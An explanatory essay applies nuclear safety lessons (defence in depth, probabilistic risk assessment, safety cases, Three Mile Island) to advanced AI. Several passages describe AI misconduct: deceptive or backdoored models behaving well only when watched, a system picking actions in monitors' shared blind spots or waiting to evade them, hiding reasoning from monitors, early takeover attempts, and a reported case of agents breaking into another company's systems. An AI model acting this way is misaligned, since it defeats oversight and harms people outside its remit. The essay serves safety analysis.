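Ee and colleagues think the nuclear principles of independence, diversity and redundancy are useful for advanced AI, but that many of the specific measures used in power plants are not. One reason is that AI is software. A spare pump helps because two pumps seldom wear out on the same day, but a spare copy of a program adds little because it contains the same bugs. Failure rates are also much harder to estimate for software than for pumps. Another reason is that AI designs change within a few years, whereas nuclear engineers work with a small number of well-understood ones. Serious nuclear accidents also tend to follow a familiar course, in which the core melts and radioactive material escapes, while AI can go wrong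 in many more ways.

Ee and colleagues also draw on Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argues that the nuclear version of defence in depth is one particular engineering approach, which became popular because of the industry's history and the physics of its plants. The industry built up long experience with a few designs and was slow to adopt new technology. Most importantly, operators can return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. AI developers lack that long experience, and they have no reliable safe state to return to once copies of a model are outside their control.

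Ee and colleagues recommend borrowing from cybersecurity instead, where defenders also deal with fast-changing systems and determined opponents. They suggest that developers check their protections by the tasks that need doing, by the stage of development, and by the methods attackers are known to use. Cybersecurity is probably the closer match, but it isn't a comforting one. Companies and researchers disclose about 20,000 new vulnerabilities in common software every year, and defenders have to choose which to fix first. A bank can survive the resulting breaches, but far fewer would be acceptable under a standard meant to prevent large-scale harm to humanity.

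### Alignment techniques that fail together

OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans for preventing misuse, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025). The paper examines whether the layers fail independently. In an example like that of the cooling trains, it considers ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the time if they always failed together, in which case nine of them would add no protection.

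Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. They then argued through each of the 49 combinations, asking whether the condition would give the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions are:

- *Cost*: developers will not or cannot accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- *Capability*: systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
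- *Deception*: systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check one another work together against people.
- *Spillover*: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- *Judging*: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
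- *Generalisation*: good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

Their results, as they tabulate them, are as follows.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings of a model's answers guide its training | Capability, deception, spillover, judging, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | Capability, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation |
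| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger system, in the hope that it will outdo its teacher | Capability, deception, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation |
| Debate | Two systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Capability, collusion, spillover, judging, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them | Deception, generalisation |
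| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a better system on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share nearly all their weaknesses. All three rely on the usual way of building a model, and on someone or something being able to judge its work. Adding AI feedback to human feedback may therefore provide little extra protection, just as a third identical cooling train adds little to a nuclear plant. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses cost more, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will pay for them. They suggest that publicly funded projects might.

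They also recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because debate might expose a deceptive system and representation engineering can still work under most of the conditions that make debate fail. But both are vulnerable to bad generalisation, and nobody had yet shown debate working as part of a leading general-purpose model. More broadly, they argue that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different ways from the others, even over one that fails less often. The arithmetic of the cooling trains points to the same conclusion.

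These are careful judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be vulnerable to both. Two techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so a developer cannot use the table to work out what fraction of failures has a shared cause. There is some experimental evidence of joint failures. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a hidden "backdoor", which made them misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberately difficult inputs could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

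All seven techniques also belong to the first layer, since they try to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out testing and monitoring, which they call promising additions because they work so differently. But training, testing and much of monitoring all depend on the model's visible behaviour, so a deceptive model that behaves well only when it is being watched could defeat several layers at once, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

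### When the hazard can look for gaps

The tsunami reached the generators because they were low down, and its course did not depend on where they were. A capable misaligned system, by contrast, might study its protections and act only where all of them were weak.

Suppose two monitors each miss one harmful action in 100, and their blind spots are unrelated. A random mistake gets past both once in 10,000 times. But a system that knows which actions fall in both blind spots can choose one of those and get past every time. The monitors are still independent in the engineer's sense, but they fail together because the system chose an action that both miss. The once-in-10,000 figure applies to accidents and is of very little use for predicting how often a system that is trying to evade the monitors will succeed.

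Nuclear plants also have human opponents, and the people who guard against them do not claim the same independence for their layers of protection. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the layers of a plant's physical protection all detect or delay an intruder, which is useful only if somebody responds. Guards at a plant face people with roughly their own abilities, but a superintelligence would, by definition, be much better than its guards at finding the gaps.

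The layers may also get weaker as the system gets stronger. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor the chance to spot a bad plan early. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A layer the company relied on had therefore become less useful while the model's capabilities grew, though this doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. Dung and Mai also list extreme capability as a threat to most of the techniques they studied. So capability is itself a common cause of failure, and a developer has to recheck every layer each time it makes its systems more capable.

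Layers of protection still help against most failures of an AI system, because most are mistakes. Mistakes aren't timed to exploit gaps in the layers, so ordinary layers work against them about as well as they do against a faulty valve. Weaker misaligned systems may try to get round the layers without knowing where the gaps are. If a monitor has only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one in twenty. One detected attempt might be enough to tell the developer that the system is misaligned, which is more useful than blocking that single action. Imperfect layers are therefore well worth building. But the 88% figure applies only if the system keeps making attempts. A system that understood the monitor well enough could wait for a better opportunity, so the layers would help most while systems were still weak and least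 once they were superintelligent, which is when Sutskever expected the most important safety work to take place.

### Whether built-in safety is a single layer

Sutskever promised to engineer safety into the system instead of adding guardrails afterwards. If he meant that a well-built superintelligence would not need the other layers, the plan departs from nuclear practice. Reactor designers value built-in safety highly, but they don't rely on it alone. For example, the IAEA's advisers place a stable core at the second of their five levels of protection, with three more behind it.

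The advisers returned to the question when companies began designing small modular reactors, which often rely on natural effects such as cooling that needs no pumps. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) accepts that these features tend to fail gradually, and reports that some designers claim they make serious core damage about ten times less likely. Designers of a few of these reactors might be able to show that the usual measures against a melted core do not apply, but they would have to prove this with a detailed analysis. The advisers did not want anyone to think that they could "eliminate" a level.

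Sutskever's promise can also be read more modestly, to mean that built-in safety comes first and the other layers back it up. That would fit nuclear practice, since the IAEA's advisers also put prevention first. SSI has not said which reading it intends.

A defender of the stronger reading could reply that a superintelligence would get through every outer layer anyway, so its own goals are the only protection that counts. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with a reactor's pressure vessel, because they cannot provide independent levels of defence against it suddenly bursting. Instead, they choose the vessel's steel carefully, leave extra margins of strength and inspect it regularly. This is the best nuclear precedent for relying on built-in safety, but it sets a demanding standard. Engineers know how steel fails and can look for cracks, while AI developers have no comparably reliable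 way to inspect a model's goals.

The fifth level protects society through off-site emergency plans, which operators and public authorities prepare and rehearse together. These plans would be needed even if the plant's design were perfect. A company that keeps its work secret until it has a superintelligence could build the other four levels alone, but to build this one it would have to tell the authorities what kind of accident to prepare for.

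## Estimating risk and proving safety before start-up

Extra layers of protection cost money, and somebody has to decide when a reactor has enough of them. For a new plant, they have to decide before the reactor has ever run, so the builder has to argue from hypothetical accidents.

### How a reactor gets permission to run

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether a reactor can start. In 1974 Congress gave it a single mission, to provide "reasonable assurance" that civil nuclear power leaves the public and the environment adequately protected. Before a reactor can start, the company that wants to run it must submit a safety analysis and convince the NRC that the reactor meets this standard. The NRC's staff check the analysis, a committee of expert advisers reviews it, and members of the public can request a hearing.

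Much of the analysis deals with *design-basis accidents*, which the plant must be able to survive. Typical ones are a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe and a severe earthquake. Engineers calculate how the plant would respond to each under pessimistic assumptions, usually including that one important piece of safety equipment fails at the same moment. The plant either passes or fails. After a pipe break, for example, the fuel's cladding must stay below about 1,200°C.

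This method depends heavily on the list. A plant could survive every accident on it and still be vulnerable to a combination of smaller failures that nobody included. *Probabilistic risk assessment* is meant to fill this gap. Engineers start with anything that might disrupt the plant, trace the combinations of failures that could follow, and estimate how often each combination will occur.

### Working through one accident

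Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. Each time, there is a 0.001 probability that both backup trains also fail, close to the earlier figure for two cooling trains with a shared weakness. If both fail, workers have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and one time in ten they are too late. Engineers draw these possibilities as an *event tree*, which branches wherever something can work or fail.

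| After outside power fails | Calculation | Times per reactor-year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one backup train works | 0.05 × 0.999 | 0.04995 | Core safe |
| Both trains fail, but power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.000045 | Core safe |
| Both trains fail and power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

The last row amounts to five damaged cores in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The American benchmark is one in 10,000 reactor-years, or 100 in a million, so this sequence accounts for a twentieth of that. A full assessment adds up a great many sequences, including those involving fires, leaks and earthquakes.

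The benchmark has less legal force than people often assume. According to an NRC history (1997), the figure was not in the Commission's 1986 policy on safety goals, and its expert advisers proposed it the following year. They later asked the Commission to make it a fundamental goal, but the Commission refused in 2000, according to an NRC transcript. Under NRC guidance, the safety goals are for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". A plant therefore gets its licence mainly by meeting detailed design rules, while the probabilities help engineers and regulators find its weak points.

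The NRC also considered a guideline that large releases of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. A plant that only just met both this figure and the one for core damage would have to prevent a large release in 99 out of 100 core-damage accidents.

An estimate based on event trees leaves out the risk from any starting event that isn't on the list. Suppose the designers of this plant overlooked a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and disables everything. Such floods would damage the core 1,000 times in a million reactor-years, which is 200 times as often as the sequence in the table and ten times the benchmark. The arithmetic in the table would still be correct, but the plant's real risk would be far higher than its engineers believed.

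### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the work. His team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites, which made the risk sound both tiny and well understood.

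Critics objected more to the study's claimed certainty than to its method. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and in 1978 the group reported that the ranges of error were "greatly understated". The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. Some of the data were sparse, and the study had trouble accounting for common-cause failures and for how operators behave in an emergency. The reviewers still considered the event trees a major advance and wanted the NRC to use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

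Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had used their method to identify small leaks and human error as important causes of core damage, and this accident involved both. Plant owners could have learned from the team's work, but the meteorite comparison had encouraged people to think there was little left to learn.

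### Why testing alone is not enough

An obvious alternative is to run the system and count its accidents. If accidents occur at a steady average rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year, a tester needs a run so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it without an accident only 5% of the time:

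e^(−T/10,000) = 0.05, so T = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 years

A single accident during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 years. All the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and several of their cores have melted.

Some nuclear accidents are too rare to measure directly, so engineers estimate their frequency from the failures that would combine to cause them. A few hundred test starts are enough to show that a diesel generator fails about 1% of the time, and grid records show how often plants lose outside power. Engineers multiply such figures together and use physics to calculate the rest, such as how quickly an uncooled core heats up. The method works because they know what the parts are, how they connect, and roughly how each one fails.

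An AI developer could reach 30,000 system-years in one year by running 30,000 copies of a model. But the copies would share the same flaws, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested. A model that behaved well until it had a real chance to take control would pass the test. Developers also change their models every few months, and each change weakens the earlier evidence.

### Adapting risk assessment to AI

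*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the most direct attempt to bring the nuclear method to AI. Assessors use its workbook to trace each path by which a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could lead to harm to society. The evidence includes test results, attempts to make the model misbehave, examination of its internals, and experience with similar systems. To judge the risk of a model getting into confidential files, for example, an assessor would list the possible methods of attack and check how often the model succeeds with them in tests.

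The assessor then assigns the likelihood and severity of each harm to broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and records the reasons. The workbook combines these into a report card for whoever decides what happens to the system. This improves on testing for a few well-known dangers because an outsider can see which assumptions the estimate depends on and challenge them.

To estimate risk, an AI assessor often has to use judgement where a nuclear engineer would use measurements. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can break a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but that nobody can break up a neural network this way. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. An AI system can also fail in ways that nobody's diagram included.

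Those judgements lose precision quickly when the assessor multiplies them. Suppose that an estimate of one catastrophe in 100,000 years is the product of three factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in five million years to one in 2,000. Although the estimate is well below the benchmark for core damage, the true rate could be well above it.

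### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on tests, calculations and records of design decisions. Others can challenge the main claim, which may or may not include a probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in British nuclear regulation to 1965.

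The main claim in a safety case for an AI model might be that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case around two dangers: a model that only pretends to be aligned, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, the developer would show what it does to control it during development, at release and afterwards.

They think that most AI safety cases so far leave out the first of these stages. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong. But an aircraft is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and its not crashing in testing is only part of the argument. An AI developer would likewise have to explain why it chose its training data and methods, and what dangers it considered before using them.

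Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why those results are enough. The researchers warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document for approving a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that asking developers to argue for safety harms their judgement, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

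Even a good safety case leaves some *residual risk*, and somebody has to accept it. British regulators ask operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues note that this weighing becomes very awkward when the harm is human extinction, because its severity appears to be infinite and even a tiny probability would justify almost any expense. AI also lacks industry standards that specify what each part of a developer's safety case has to prove.

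Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives a more specific list for one danger, a model that secretly works against its developer's controls. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
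- Monitors would have noticed the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends on the fourth, and the calculation used for reactor-years shows how much. Suppose a developer monitors a million sessions and detects no attempt at subversion. If the monitor catches every attempt, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million. If it catches only one attempt in 100, that limit rises to three in 10,000. If nobody knows what share it catches, the developer can't use the million sessions to set a limit.

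### Proof instead of probability

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed proving that an AI system is safe, which is a stronger standard than a well-supported argument. Their plan has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system will avoid them. For a system that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations of the grid and the specification would set limits on voltage. The proof would cover every situation the equations allow, including ones no tester would have thought of.

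The output can be a guarantee or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either holds only as far as the world model is accurate. The seL4 operating-system kernel has a similar limitation. It has about 8,700 lines of code and took some 200,000 lines of proof, but the proof assumes that the processor works as described. It therefore could not rule out the Spectre attacks that researchers revealed in 2018, which exploit the way real processors run instructions before it is certain they are needed.

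A world model for a superintelligence would have to cover far more than a processor, including how people respond to persuasion. Its specification would have to define harm to humanity mathematically. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can work even for the networks themselves, because engineers have struggled to apply them to ordinary software.

ARIA, a British government research agency, nevertheless put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that somebody had used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in such a form. If proofs become easy to produce, the plan's main remaining obstacle is describing the world. The plan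 would therefore suit narrow uses such as running a grid, where engineers already have good equations, better than a general system that chooses its own tasks.

### Tegmark's calculation

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, has also asked developers to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He calls this probability the *Compton constant*, after Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of this had been worse than about three in a million.

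The physicists compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose by radiation, rather than calculating the odds of ignition. The losses were larger, so the reaction would die out, like a chain reaction with k below 1. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later insisted that ignition had been impossible. The reassurance rested on a physical law with a margin for error. Even that isn't perfect protection, as the unexpected lithium reaction in the Castle Bravo test showed.

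In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three MIT colleagues tried to provide the missing calculation for AI. They treated supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. Language models of different abilities played four games, including a debate and one in which a model hides a flaw in a computer program. The researchers gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess, and fitted curves to show how skill at each game rises with general ability.

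The curves let them estimate how well supervision would work in a chain where each overseer supervises a slightly stronger one. They considered a final system 400 Elo points above the original overseer, a gap at which the weaker chess player scores about 9%. The estimated success rate was about 52% in the debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games, and it fell further as the gap grew. Tegmark has estimated that the Compton constant for a race to AGI is above 90%.

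The estimate extrapolates far beyond these games. Nobody knows whether the curves continue as ability rises, how many Elo points separate people from a superintelligence, or how closely a game about hidden code resembles an attempt to take over a data centre. Losing one contest might also give the developer a useful warning. The calculation is more persuasive as an argument against relying on an untested chain of AI supervisors than as an estimate. If several companies had to publish such a figure and defend the steps behind it, outsiders could see where the companies disagreed. Tegmark hopes that agreement on a high number would create political support for international safety rules.

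### What developers now do before training

OpenAI has moved closer to the nuclear order of events since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment", as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.)

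On 28 September OpenAI made this a general position. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

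Timing is the most important part of this proposal. A safety case for release comes too late for a model that could do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about outside testers, who until recently often saw only the finished model shortly before release.

The guidelines ask developers to keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and to decide how much awareness of being tested in a model would block further training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a serious alarm. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement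 learning, not internal deployment or release. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had gone further by putting safety cases into use and requiring a safety review before a model moves to each new stage.

All of these vetoes belong to people inside the company. OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining the four claims about subversion. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they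 fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. These evaluators can publish criticism, which is valuable, but unlike the NRC they can't refuse a licence.

The *system card* that a developer publishes with a new model shows what safety evidence is currently available. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, places the model at OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks and says it is the company's first released model at the High level for AI self-improvement. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at getting its written reasoning past a monitor. The signs that it recognises tests more often make its scores weaker evidence of alignment than GPT-6 Astra's were.

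The card openly reports these problems and describes much of what the model can do and how it compares with the last one, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require such an estimate. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of models at these levels, and OpenAI's leadership decides when they have.

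OpenAI later proposed shared limits on capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants to base them partly on a number called *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Because perplexity measures capability, it is more like a reactor's power rating than its accident rate. A regulator could use it to decide when to demand a safety case, but not to judge whether the case is believable.

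### What nuclear-grade evidence would contain

A developer that claimed to meet the nuclear standard would need to state how much risk it considers acceptable. It could not borrow the benchmark for core damage, because a damaged core usually stays mostly inside its containment. If losing control of a superintelligence killed everyone, a risk of one in 10,000 a year would amount to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and a risk of one in a million would amount to 8,000. A regulator or legislature would have to choose the figure, because the public would bear the risk.

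The developer would then need to list the ways its system could cause a catastrophe and explain why it believes the list is nearly complete. Researchers can measure some of the steps toward a catastrophe, for example by training models to evade a monitor and counting how many attempts the monitor catches. If the developer multiplies several such figures to estimate the risk, it would have to show that one clever system could not defeat all the protections together.

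Measurements on today's models are weak evidence about a much stronger one unless a theory connects them, as one did for Fermi's piles. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of how training shapes a model's goals, whose predictions developers had published in advance and confirmed on increasingly capable systems. Developers would also need to be able to check a model's goals even when it could detect that it was being tested, which would probably require examining its internals as well as its behaviour.

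All of this would have to be ready before the training stage that could make the system dangerous, and it would have to convince someone with the power to refuse permission. No developer has produced such evidence even for current models. Under reactor rules, a company without it would not be allowed to start.

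## Learning from accidents when the first failure may be final

The second reactor at Three Mile Island had a licence from the NRC and had been in commercial service for three months when about half its core melted. American reactors became much safer afterwards, largely because the industry studied what had gone wrong. Nuclear safety therefore came partly from analysis before start-up and partly from accidents that people survived. The developer of a superintelligence may not get to learn from accidents this way.

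### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down within seconds, as designed. Rising pressure in the cooling system had opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours.

A light in the control room went out when the controls signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve had moved, and the operators took this to mean that it was shut. They also saw a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. They had been trained not to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically and would probably have saved the core if left running. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes,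 and nothing separated the urgent ones from the rest.

The reactor vessel held, and the containment kept almost all the radioactive material inside. Most studies have found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby. The designers had failed to prevent the accident, but their containment limited the harm, and investigators could later open the reactor and see what had happened to the core.

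The industry could have learned the same lesson from a much less serious incident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone found the valve after about 20 minutes. In February 1978, one of the manufacturer's engineers wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants. The warning still hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island when the accident happened there thirteen months later.

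### How operators came to inspect one another

A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It put much of the blame on poor training, confusing procedures and the industry's belief that its plants were already safe enough.

The NRC then required changes at every American plant. Emergency instructions had depended on operators knowing which accident they were facing. Under the new ones, operators started from what they could observe, such as whether water still covered the core. Companies added instruments that showed whether a valve had really moved, put an engineer trained in accidents on every shift, and built simulators that copied their own control rooms.

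The companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other companies' plants to watch each plant at work and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes staff more willing to speak openly. But chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO also collects reports of faults from every plant and warns other plants where the same faults could occur. A system like this might have got the Davis-Besse warning to Three Mile Island.

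In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why competing managers put up with this. A serious accident at the worst plant could turn the public against the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care how well the others were run. But peer pressure had limits, and INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC found that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

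A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this decline INPO caused, because rules, equipment and experience all improved over the same period.

### How often cores have melted

Five commercial power reactors have had severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. (This leaves out several smaller accidents, mostly at early or experimental reactors, in which a little of the fuel melted.) Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years, that is

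5 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 reactor-years

or two and a half times the American benchmark of one in 10,000.

The three melts at Fukushima had a single cause, however, so it's better to count accidents rather than melts. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700 reactor-years. With so few events, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The record is therefore worse than the benchmark but doesn't prove that reactors as a whole have missed it.

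The nuclear industry also seems to have learned. Two of the three accidents happened in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, and only one in the 16,000 since. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth of the record would be about 10%. That suggests the risk fell, but the drop in unplanned shutdowns is better evidence because there were many more of them.

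### Patel's objection to Sutskever

Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcast host, argued for learning from use when he spoke to Sutskever in 2025. In *Ilya Sutskever*, he says he can't think of another engineering field in which people made the finished product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux, the widely used operating system, are much harder to find. He thinks this is mostly because people used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them. He sees no reason why AGI or superintelligence should be different.

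Patel also argues that the danger goes beyond a single malevolent machine. Nobody yet knows how people will use something so powerful or how it will affect them, so he prefers that the public get access gradually, which would spread out the disruption and give people time to prepare.

Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the only question was what a company released first. He imagined a superintelligence that starts out like a very able fifteen-year-old, eager but ignorant, and learns each job partly by trial and error. That answers Patel's point about giving people time to adjust, but not fully his point about safety. A superintelligence would now be making the errors, whereas the early failures of aircraft and Linux involved systems that people could ground or patch.

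Nuclear history supports Patel on training, control rooms and emergency procedures. But Fermi's team succeeded mostly by thinking. They used measurements on smaller piles to predict how their own would behave, and they were right the first time.

### Why the first failure could be the last

After a plane crash, engineers can examine the wreckage, the flight recorder and thousands of other aircraft, but a superintelligence that took control might leave nobody able to investigate. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this problem using the terms "Before" and "After". Developers have to align an AI system before it is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the alignment has to hold in the new conditions afterwards, when the system could do either if it tried.

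Observing weaker systems might not reveal how a superintelligence will behave. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compared AI training with human evolution. An observer of early humans could have believed that they cared about having as many descendants as possible, or that they cared about things like food and sex that happened to lead to descendants. Both theories predicted successful reproduction, but only the second predicted birth control. Similarly, a model's helpful behaviour today could mean that it has the right goals, or that it has other goals that happen to produce helpful behaviour in training.

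Soares thinks a model's unusual behaviour is more informative because the two theories make different predictions about it. He thinks cases such as chatbots encouraging delusions, even though they can say that they shouldn't, favour the theory of odd goals. But such failures could also come from poor judgement that better training will fix, so they don't show which theory is right.

Supervision changes along with the system being supervised. One researcher whose views Reed summarises accepts that the companies' safety plans might work, but points out that all the evidence comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways. He expects a significant change once models surpass their human supervisors, at which point existing experiments stop being informative. Paul Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to suit what they believe an evaluator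 is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

A weak AI system might still give a warning by attempting a takeover too early. If it expected stronger systems to replace it, it might try with only a 10% chance of success. A failed attempt would be very valuable to its developers, but it would not show them how to align a later system that had a 95% chance of succeeding.

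### The gradualist reply

Many researchers think this contrast between before and after is too sharp. If capabilities grow through many intermediate stages, developers can see which methods are starting to fail and fix them while the failures are still small. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that superhuman systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones, so lessons from current models should carry over. He does not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment.

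Barak puts more weight on detecting misuse and failure than on preventing every instance. He compares this to protecting a house, where a burglar alarm does more than a lock. Someone who wants dangerous help needs to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every query, and a developer that investigates what it detects may find new dangers before they do large-scale damage. But Barak doesn't think this makes AI safety easy. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and he expects AI to have much less time.

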